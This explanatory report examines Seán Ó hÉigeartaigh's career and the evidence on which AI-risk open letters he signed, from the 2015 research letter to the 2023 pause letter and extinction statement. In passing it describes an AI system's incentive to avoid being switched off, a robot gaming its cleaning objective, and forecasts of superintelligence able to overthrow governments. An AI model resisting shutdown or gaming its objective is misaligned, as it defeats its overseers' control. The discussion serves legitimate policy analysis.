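# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the open letters on AI risk

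## Who Ó hÉigeartaigh is and what the record of signatures shows

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh researches the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Cambridge, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might keep the technology safe. He was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically damage its future. He went on to direct a Cambridge programme on advanced AI.

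Over the same years, people worried about AI published a series of open letters. A letter of January 2015 called for research on making AI safe and useful. The Asilomar principles of January 2017 proposed shared norms for the field. In March 2023 a letter called for a pause in training the largest models, and in May 2023 a one-sentence statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh signed both of the 2023 texts. The evidence that he signed the earlier two is weaker than one might expect, given that he attended the conferences behind them.

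### The posts and the titles

Ó hÉigeartaigh came to AI from genetics and received a doctorate in genome evolution from Trinity College Dublin in 2012. His *Curriculum Vitae*, from about 2015, lists his early posts. From September 2011 to April 2014 he managed the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. From September 2013 to April 2015 he was also Senior Academic Manager, in effect a deputy director, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the research group led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He was already working on AI in these years, organising a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people) and publishing a 2014 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on the errors in famous predictions about AI.

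The same CV says he became executive director of CSER in October 2014, although it dates the work of setting up the centre to 2013–2015. A later profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, gives the same founding period, then lists him as leading CSER's major research projects from 2015 to 2020 and as Acting Director from 2021 to 2023. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) treat his Oxford job as over by January 2015, three months before the end date in the CV.

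Open letters and profiles give Ó hÉigeartaigh different job titles. A copy of the names on the pause letter of March 2023, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), lists him as "Executive Director" of CSER, although by the CSaP dates he was Acting Director in those years. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, lists him as director of the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme. In April 2025, the organisers of a Singapore conference on AI headed their profile of him, SCAI's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* (2025), with the title Director of CSER, but the text below calls him director of the AI programme. Most likely, he held several roles at once and people who compile lists used whichever title they had to hand. The titles are enough to identify him, but they are not reliable for dating his career.

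The AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, a joint venture of CSER and another Cambridge centre, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, studies the global risks and governance of advanced AI. According to CSaP, Ó hÉigeartaigh's work there covers foresight, rules for the most capable systems and the geopolitics of AI. He leads projects that build cooperation on AI governance with research leaders in China and elsewhere, and he has co-chaired the international governance programme of the World AI Conference, China's large annual AI gathering. He has also advised the OECD, the United Nations and the UK government, up to ministerial level. CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* describes an earlier meeting he attended in Japan on global cooperation over AI, where more than half of the roughly 100 people present came from Japan and nearby countries. His China work is directly relevant to the letters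 because a common objection to any slowdown in AI is that a rival country would carry on.

A more recent list, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, describes him as a Cambridge professor and Associate Director of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### CSER, FLI and CAIS

CSER is a university research centre, and AI is only one of its subjects. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype. In 2015 its advisers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

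The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. It organised three of the four texts. The physicist Max Tegmark was its president at the time of the pause letter, and Tallinn is also one of its co-founders.

FLI and CSER were close from the start, partly through funding. FLI held a private conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, which led to the first open letter days later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) credits Tallinn, FLI and CSER together with the funding and organisational support. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities research centre, names FLI and CSER as the organisers and Tallinn as the funder. Tallinn also co-sponsored the follow-up conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where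 the principles took shape, as Conn (2017) records in *Beneficial AI 2017*. CSER's praise for FLI's texts may be sincere, but it isn't independent, because CSER had helped the project along.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, wrote the May 2023 statement. Its overlap with the other two organizations shows in the signatories, who include all three founders of CSER, as well as Tegmark and FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, making this a much wider circle than the one around Tallinn.

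### Signing is not the same as praising

A signatory is a person whose name is on the published list of signatures. An endorsement is public praise or argument for a text, and people often endorse letters they have not signed. The CRASSH essay, for example, makes a long and friendly argument for the 2015 letter and calls the moment possibly pivotal for the field, but does not say whether its author had signed.

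Talking to journalists about a letter shows even less about whether someone signed it. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists the centre's media appearances from spring 2023. Shahar Avin discussed the letter on the BBC World Service, and John Burden discussed it on The World. Their entries don't show whether they signed the letter or agreed with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's entry does show that he signed, because it records that he discussed "why he had signed" on the BBC's World at One.

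A director's signature does not necessarily represent the whole centre, even when the centre's name is printed beside it. Below a statement of goals and values that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees, Price and Tallinn all signed, CSER notes that individuals "are not signing on behalf of their organisation". CSER's help with the 2015 conference also does not mean that everyone who worked at CSER signed the letter.

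### How the organisers check names

On its page for the 2015 signatories, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its data team. For a signature to count as "verified", FLI must also have been in direct contact with the person, or the person must have publicly declared that they signed, in a statement that can be found online. On its page for the Asilomar principles, FLI also gives an address for people whose names have appeared in error, which suggests that this happens.

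In the first days after the pause letter appeared in March 2023, its list of signatories included people who had not signed, among them Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

Hardly anyone will have believed that the president of China had signed, but LeCun's name was plausible because he had signed FLI's letter in 2015. Without his denial, even a careful reader could have believed the entry. Most people on a list of thousands are not famous enough for anyone to notice a forgery, and some will never learn that their name is there. A single entry on the early list is therefore weak evidence that the person signed, and copies of the list don't strengthen it because they repeat whatever was on the original.

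CAIS used a simpler procedure. It emails people who sign to ask them to confirm their identity, and warns of a small delay before names appear. The email check proves only that somebody controls the address on the form, which is good evidence of identity for a university account but weak evidence for an account opened the same day.

### What the evidence shows for each text

| Text | Date | Organiser | Request | Ó hÉigeartaigh's part |
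|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Priorities letter | January 2015 | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Attended the conference behind it; signature unconfirmed |
| Asilomar AI Principles | January 2017 | FLI | Support for 23 principles | Attended the conference and praised the principles; signature unconfirmed |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Signed; CSER confirms it |
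| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | CAIS | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Signed; on CAIS's own list |

Both FLI texts were released before the dates now shown on the institute's website, which are 28 October 2015 for the research letter and 11 August 2017 for the principles. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the research letter for FLI on 11 January 2015, and the principles had more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017.

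A 2015 group photograph shows Ó hÉigeartaigh in the back row at Puerto Rico, between the computer scientist Tom Mitchell and Huw Price. His name is absent from the selection of prominent signatories in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), but that means little, because the selection includes fewer than a hundred of the 11,251 names. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), published on 11 January when the letter had a little over 70 signatures, listed the people from CSER who had signed: all three founders and the advisers Margaret Boden, Hawking, Musk and Murray Shanahan. It did not list Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director. A centre listing its own signatories would normally include the person who runs it, so the omission is some evidence that he did not sign in the first days. He may still be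 among the thousands who signed later.

Ó hÉigeartaigh attended the conference again in 2017, and this time he is on record about the result. He called it encouraging to see the AI community drafting and supporting the principles, congratulated FLI, and said he was "delighted" that CSER's researchers and advisers had "helped develop and agree them". He clearly endorsed the principles, but CSER (2017), which published his remarks and invited readers to consider signing, did not mention a signature of his. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) gives a total of 5,720 signatures, and it remains unclear whether his is among them.

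A search of the lists under one spelling may miss Ó hÉigeartaigh. He appears as "Sean O'Heigeartaigh" on the pause letter, "Sean O hEigeartaigh" on CSER's statement of values and "ÓhÉigeartaigh" in his own publications.

His signature on the pause letter is the best documented of the four. His name is twentieth in the *List of Signatories*, directly after four people from FLI. The entry has the same wording in two other copies, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which was posted to a Google group, and SchoolsCompared's *Stop Now Further Development of Chat GPT and Other AI*. The names just above it differ: one copy has Craig Peters of Getty Images where another has Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Valerie Pisano of the research institute Mila. The copies were probably made at different times, which would mean that his entry stayed on the list through at least one round of changes. Other entries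 on the list in March 2023 would still leave some doubt about his. CSER's report of the BBC interview removes that doubt, and it is the kind of public declaration that FLI now accepts as verification.

The evidence that Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the May 2023 statement is the list published by its organiser, CAIS. He appears under "Other Notable Figures", the category for signatories who are not AI scientists. His name has its accents, and his title matches the CSaP profile. There is no denial, and no sign of the trouble that FLI had with false names. The list does not show when he signed. An archived copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* shows that the statement was online by 31 May 2023, and CAIS kept the form open for new names after that.

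## The 2015 call for research and the 2017 Asilomar principles

The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", produced the first open letter and an accompanying list of research priorities. Most of the four-paragraph letter describes how well the field was doing. Speech recognition and self-driving cars had improved, investment was growing, and the signatories thought AI might one day help to end disease and poverty. Their one recommendation, in the text the Future of Life Institute published, was more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". They also stated this aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

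The letter does not mention extinction. Its strongest word for danger is "pitfalls", and it contains no request that anyone slow down. That made it easy to sign. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Jen-Hsun Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA signed it, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of an institute devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI. We can therefore infer little from a signature about how worried the signer was.

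### What "robust" and "beneficial" mean

The letter leaves the definitions of "robust" and "beneficial" to the attached Future of Life Institute list. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote up the list as a journal article later that year. They call AI robust when its benefits are guaranteed, and they split the work of making it robust into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that a system that meets its specification does nothing unwanted. Security means keeping attackers out, and control means that people can still correct the system once it is running.

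"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity problem with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can also empty its dirt container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. It has followed its instructions perfectly, but the designer should have asked for a clean floor.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also put the point formally. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is flawless, the outcome can be bad, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was not what people wanted. No proof can show that ψ is the right requirement, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

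"Beneficial" covers AI's effects on society even when the machines work. The research questions include which jobs AI will automate first, what will happen to those workers' wages, whether anyone can define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them, and whether such a ban would hold. Legal liability is another topic. According to the article, if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

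The second half of the list deals with AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, and its concerns are much closer to those of the later letters. A system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task if it is off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark want research on systems without this tendency. They also quote a Stanford study on whether superintelligent systems could "threaten humanity", but report that an earlier panel of AI researchers was sceptical of any sudden explosion in machine intelligence. They still argue for the research by comparing it to home insurance, where a modest premium is justified even if the chance of a fire is low, as long as it isn't negligible.

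### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument for the letter

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the supportive essay on the CRASSH website in the week the letter came out. FLI published a slightly different version under his name on 1 February 2015. He argues for the research in five steps.

He starts from the claim that AI is a general purpose technology, meaning one that changes how people develop many other technologies. It could speed up any field that depends on analysing a lot of data, including climate science and health research, and the disruption would be just as widespread. He mentions automated jobs, accidents involving self-driving cars and weapons that might conflict with human rights.

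Progress had also quickened, with deep learning and other statistical methods bringing rapid gains in areas such as image and speech recognition after years of little progress, so effects on society that had seemed remote now seemed pressing. Few people would dispute either claim today.

The essay's main technical concern is that powerful systems may behave in ways nobody predicted. Ó hÉigeartaigh warns against "black boxes", systems whose workings people can't entirely understand. He asks whether engineers can ever be perfectly confident that a system will do what they want and, if they can't, how to build in limits that allow only safe actions.

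He then says that the problems "will become harder the longer we wait". He gives almost no argument for this, and it is less obvious than the rest. Over time, systems can grow more complex and companies and governments can come to depend on them, which makes mistakes harder to undo. But researchers who wait can study advanced AI directly, while those in 2015 had to guess what it would look like, and some of their guesses were bound to be wrong. The best defence of the claim is probably that research fields take years to build, whatever the systems turn out to be.

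The last step in Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is that "we can't assume we'll get it right by default." This claim is modest, since it requires only that good results depend on somebody doing the work, not that disaster is likely. He concludes from these steps that technical researchers, lawyers, economists, policymakers and philosophers should start working together now, and that the public should have a say.

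### Does the flash crash support him?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's only example of unexpected behaviour is "the role of algorithms in the 2010 financial flash crash". On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the two American market regulators' account, in which a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Panic raises trading volume, so such a rule can make a program sell faster as the market gets worse.

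The rule was crude, but anyone who read it could understand it, and the program did what its users had told it to do. It had the same problem as the vacuum cleaner, and φ failed as well, because the rule was safe only in a market with enough buyers. Buy orders for these futures had already fallen from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The regulators concluded, in a passage that the SEC Historical Society quotes, that automated selling in a stressed market can cause extreme price moves, especially when the program ignores prices.

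A human trader also manipulated the same market that day. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how Sarao, a trader in Britain, flooded the market with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. These made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders on the book, and he admitted that they contributed to the imbalance behind the crash. Regulators did not charge him until April 2015, so Ó hÉigeartaigh could not have known about this when he wrote.

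The example does support a narrower claim, that simple programs can together produce a result that none of their designers intended. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, so no sudden change in their behaviour is needed to explain the crash. The episode also gives some support to his idea of built-in limits. An automatic safeguard halted trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price stabilised, but some individual shares and funds kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. The flash crash is weak evidence for the worry about systems that nobody understands, though, and Ó hÉigeartaigh would have done better with an example of a machine that had learned its own behaviour.

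### "Decades away at least"

The two versions of the essay differ most where Ó hÉigeartaigh discusses AI with human-level general intelligence. In the Cambridge version, he cites Stephen Hawking and others for the view that it would be "the most transformative invention in human history", and adds that "we're still decades away, or possibly even centuries". In the FLI version, the description is "transformative and potentially risky", and the estimate is "decades away at least, according to most experts and surveys".

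It is unknown whether Ó hÉigeartaigh or an editor at FLI made the changes. The mention of risk brings the text closer to what both organisations exist to study. Ó hÉigeartaigh now credits the timing estimate to other people, which makes the claim more cautious, but "at least" also makes it stronger by turning decades into a minimum. Both versions say "luckily" and "we need that time".

Forecasters in late 2026 mostly expect much less of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student, now sits on OpenAI's board. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*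 (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, superintelligence (AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) could be strong enough to overthrow the government within a year.

Ege Erdil still expects a long wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. Erdil's timeline has shortened too. In 2025, Erdil told Patel that artificial general intelligence was three decades away.

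These forecasts concern slightly different things, so they can't settle the matter exactly, but none of the three supports "centuries". The year 2040 is 25 years after the essay, so on Erdil's view "decades" was about right. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the gap was closer to twelve years and the experts Ó hÉigeartaigh relied on were badly wrong.

Most of his argument holds whether advanced AI is two years away or twenty. AI is a general purpose technology in either case, and its progress has sped up far beyond what he described. His claims that AI can behave in unpredicted ways and that good results don't come by default matter more if time is short, because there are fewer chances to correct mistakes. Christiano has spent more than a decade on the kind of research the letter requested, and he thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

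Ó hÉigeartaigh's remedy was to build a research field and bring lawyers, economists and the public into the discussion. That takes years, which he assumed would be available. If they are not, research alone is an inadequate answer to his own premises, and somebody has to find a faster answer or get more time. The letter holds up better than the essay here, because the insurance argument in its attached list needs only a non-negligible chance of success and does not mention luck.

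### How the Asilomar principles came about

FLI held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. This time FLI wanted a statement of what AI should be for and how people should develop it.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were developed. FLI's staff read existing reports on AI, listed the views in them and condensed the list into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed the people who were coming and revised the draft heavily. At the conference, small groups went through the draft, proposed new principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then polled all the participants on each version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of them supported, which left 23.

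With a 90% threshold, just over a tenth of the attendees could block a sentence, so the safest wording was one that hardly anybody would object to. In Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, Patrick Lin, an ethicist who attended, described the difficulty of setting standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". The 90% also measures agreement among people at FLI's own conference, not across the field.

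Even signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle against making strong assumptions about the limits of AI, but disliked that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was close. He was far more worried about job losses and terrorists, and told FLI that talk of superhuman AI distracted from them.

### What five of the principles ask for

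The Future of Life Institute groups the principles into research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. In places they go well beyond the 2015 letter. Under Principle 5, on race avoidance, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The worry is that a developer who takes time over safety may lose the lead to one who doesn't, so each cuts corners even if all would prefer to be careful. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote papers about this problem. Despite its heading, the principle contains no call to stop racing, and it does not specify which safety standards count.

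Principle 18 reads, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not specify how to avoid one, and it does not mention a ban, whose enforceability the 2015 list had questioned. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, thought the race had already begun, with "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Governments have been slow to act. The Future of Life Institute reported that in September 2026 ministers and UN officials were still calling on states to start negotiating a binding treaty.

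The 2015 letter does not mention extinction, but principle 21 of the Asilomar principles does cover it. The principle requires planning and mitigation for risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", that are "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, so on this reasoning even an unlikely extinction calls for a very large effort. But the principle gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 0.01% can both sign it and still differ a hundredfold on how much effort is due.

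Principle 22 calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The fear is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. AI is now speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. But human staff still do part of the work, and the models also do many other jobs. A company could therefore fairly say that it had never "designed" a system to improve itself, and the wording doesn't make clear whether the principle would apply.

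Principle 23 says that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization". It assumes that building superintelligence could be acceptable and sets conditions on its purpose, but does not say who would judge whether a developer had met them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh did not comment on any of these principles individually. In the statement congratulating FLI, which CSER published on 31 January 2017, he also called the conference "an important moment in the development of AI" and looked forward to "more partners from around the world joining this crucial global conversation". The last remark fits his later work with Chinese researchers and suggests he did not think the conversation was global enough yet. The statement offers little evidence of what he thought about extinction or self-improving AI in 2017.

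### Vague and unenforceable?

The obvious criticism of the Asilomar principles is that they are too vague to break and carry no penalties. Words such as "commensurate", "strict" and "widely shared" leave almost every hard decision to the reader. The 2015 research list included "verifiability of compliance" and "enforceability" among the tests of a good policy, and the principles fail both.

California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, with a vote of 39–0 in the State Senate according to LegiPlex. The measure was a resolution expressing support and placed no duty on any company. The Future of Life Institute's staff called the endorsement historic in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), but conceded in the same announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

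In 2023, a member of the Assembly introduced a new resolution endorsing the principles. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) repeats the sponsor's view that the principles are not legally binding but offer a useful framework, and adds that they could guide decisions on matters such as facial recognition. The Assembly passed the resolution 74–0, but CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that it died in a Senate committee. Bills with legal force fared even worse that year. Appropriations committees held back one to create a state AI office and another to regulate automated decision tools, so the unanimous votes for the principles are poor evidence that legislators were ready to impose binding rules.

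The best reply is that shared language has to come before shared rules, and that a text which companies, academics and governments can all accept is a reasonable place to begin. Jessica Fjeld, who led a study of AI principles documents, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that companies, governments and advocacy groups had converged on general themes. This makes it more likely that the principles expressed a real consensus, though it does not show that Asilomar created it. The format has also lasted, as Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) set out a separate list in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* after a conference of more than 100 experts at the same site, although the organisers adopted that text themselves.

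The principles were vague, but they were also useful to critics, who could quote them back at Hassabis and the other industry leaders who had signed them. FLI did this in March 2023, when it quoted principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", in its letter calling for a pause.

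## The 2023 call to pause the training of larger models

FLI's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, eight days earlier. The 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles had left companies free to carry on as they were. FLI counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and now shows 31,810.

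### What would stop and what would carry on

The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, AI companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols had to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

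Most AI work would have continued during the pause. Companies could have kept selling GPT-4 and trying to make it more accurate and reliable, and anyone training a smaller model could have carried on. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) adds that the demand concerned only "a very small pool of actors" able to train such large models.

According to the same page, FLI's staff drafted the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits that work on AI. FLI does not name the nonprofit heads, so it is unclear whether Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of them. The other signatories first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign.

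The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", although FLI later suggested a limit on the total computation used to train a model. It also does not say what would end the pause. FLI conceded that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", so a six-month pause was either too short for its purpose or the first part of a longer one.

### The argument in premises

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

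1. AI systems that can compete with humans pose profound risks to society, as researchers have shown and leading AI companies admit.
2. Current systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.
3. Developers should plan for advanced AI with care that matches the stakes.
4. They are not doing so. Companies are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control".
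5. Decisions this large should not rest with "unelected tech leaders".
6. Nobody should develop powerful AI, therefore, until there is good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable.
7. Nobody has that confidence about systems beyond GPT-4, so companies should stop training them for now.

The last premise is implicit, and the argument depends mostly on the sixth, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. That is normal for a new drug but was not normal for software. The insurance argument in the 2015 research list was much easier to accept, because research requires only a modest sacrifice. A pause requires a far bigger one, and the letter contains no estimate of its size.

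The letter makes a weak case for acting in March 2023 in particular. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the computation used for them grows. The letter responds, "That point is now," but gives no reason to stop at GPT-4 rather than at the model before or after it.

FLI also had to show that a pause was possible. The letter cites earlier pauses on human cloning and on "gain-of-function" research, which makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. The FAQ adds that biologists halted some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s, before the first Asilomar conference. That precedent is encouraging, but those biologists, unlike AI companies, were not competing for customers.

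Alongside the pause, the letter asked AI developers to work with policymakers on governance. At a minimum, it wanted:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
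- public funding for technical safety research
- well-funded institutions to handle economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's own reasons

Besides the World at One interview about why he had signed, Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed the letter on another BBC programme, The Context, and spoke to the Irish Times about the development of AI. CSER lists all three interviews but quotes nothing from them, and the broadcasts appear to have no public transcripts, so this report cannot give his stated reasons for signing. His research on AI races shows why a pause might have appealed to him, but not that he signed for that reason.

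Ó hÉigeartaigh did not necessarily agree with the text. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed, and many disagreed with large parts of the letter. The students emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, plus nearly all the early ones connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke to 21 people.

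Almost nobody had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

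They did share a belief that AI was moving too fast and a wish to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Many worried most about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give cautious companies "some cover". At the other end of the range, James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build it.

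The study was a course paper with a small sample. About three-quarters of the people the students wrote to did not contribute, and those who did may have been the ones with reservations to explain. One interviewee had not signed the letter. Still, the answers are good evidence that a signature on it can mean several different things. Ó hÉigeartaigh is not among the 27 people Struckman and Kupiec thank by name. Some contributors stayed anonymous, so he could have taken part, but nothing suggests that he did.

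### Hype and present harms

The first footnote of the letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days all four had publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it directed attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and flooding the world with synthetic text and images. In *The call for an AI halt disguises the real problems with tech*, Jason Walsh (2023) similarly wrote that the letter only added to hype about what AI could do.

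The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of problems are "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it admitted it might be wrong about how close AGI was. It added that AI could already do harm without being general, and cited a drug-discovery model that researchers had used in 2022 to generate new biochemical weapons.

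The critics were right about the pause, which would have left existing products on sale and existing harms in place. They were less fair to the rest of the letter. Its proposals for liability, watermarking and audits would all apply to present harms, and its first two questions are about propaganda and jobs. The complaint that FLI exaggerated where AI was heading is also harder to defend now that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

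The suspicion of hype has nevertheless continued since the letter. In 2026, Anthropic suggested a temporary pause in AI research and development. Abeba Birhane, who runs an AI accountability lab at Trinity College Dublin, called the warning a "clever marketing trick", according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*. It is reasonable to suspect this of a company selling AI, but less reasonable to suspect it of academics who signed the 2023 letter and had nothing to sell.

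### Would a pause backfire?

Some critics accepted that the risks were serious but thought a pause would increase them. They argued that chips would keep improving while training stopped, so the first model after a pause could be a bigger and more surprising advance than its predecessor. Careful companies would also be more likely to comply than careless ones, which would then take the lead. Safety researchers would lose the chance to study newer models, which may behave differently from older ones.

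The letter has a partial answer to each of these. It required all the key actors to take part, so a pause by the careful companies alone would not have met its terms. It also endorsed OpenAI's suggestion of limiting the growth in computation, which could prevent a sudden jump after the pause. Researchers could still have studied GPT-4, which they were far from understanding. But all this assumes that somebody could check who was training what. In March 2023 there was no system for doing so, and careless companies would break a pause that nobody could verify.

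The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a commenter who used to think that slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commenter changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents now speed up the best safety researchers, which makes an extra six months far more valuable. If that's right, a pause in 2023 would have improved safety less than one today. But people who wait for the most valuable moment to pause may have no time left to organise one.

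### China and the "out-of-control race"

Another common objection is that rivals abroad, above all in China, will catch up if American companies stop. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by being first to build a system they can't control. The first answer covers only a six-month pause, though, and the institute itself expected the work to take longer. The second will persuade only a rival who also believes the system would be uncontrollable.

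Ó hÉigeartaigh had been writing about this problem for more than five years when he signed. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assesses the dangers of an actual AI race and of the race narrative, the habit of describing AI development as a contest. It warns that these can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. It then looks for other ways to describe the work that would make cooperation easier. The paper shared the best paper award at the 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

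On this view, each time American leaders say "we can't pause because China won't", they give Chinese leaders a reason to think that America is racing. Chinese leaders do the same when they say it about America.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a paper on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a long passage that appears to come from this paper. According to the passage, the contest between the United States and China for AI dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards remains to date" one. It adds that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, that almost all the strong talk of a race comes from the West, and that many of the people promoting it stand to gain through investments or looser regulation. The race to AGI that does exist is, in the passage's words, "between predominantly US-headquartered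 companies".

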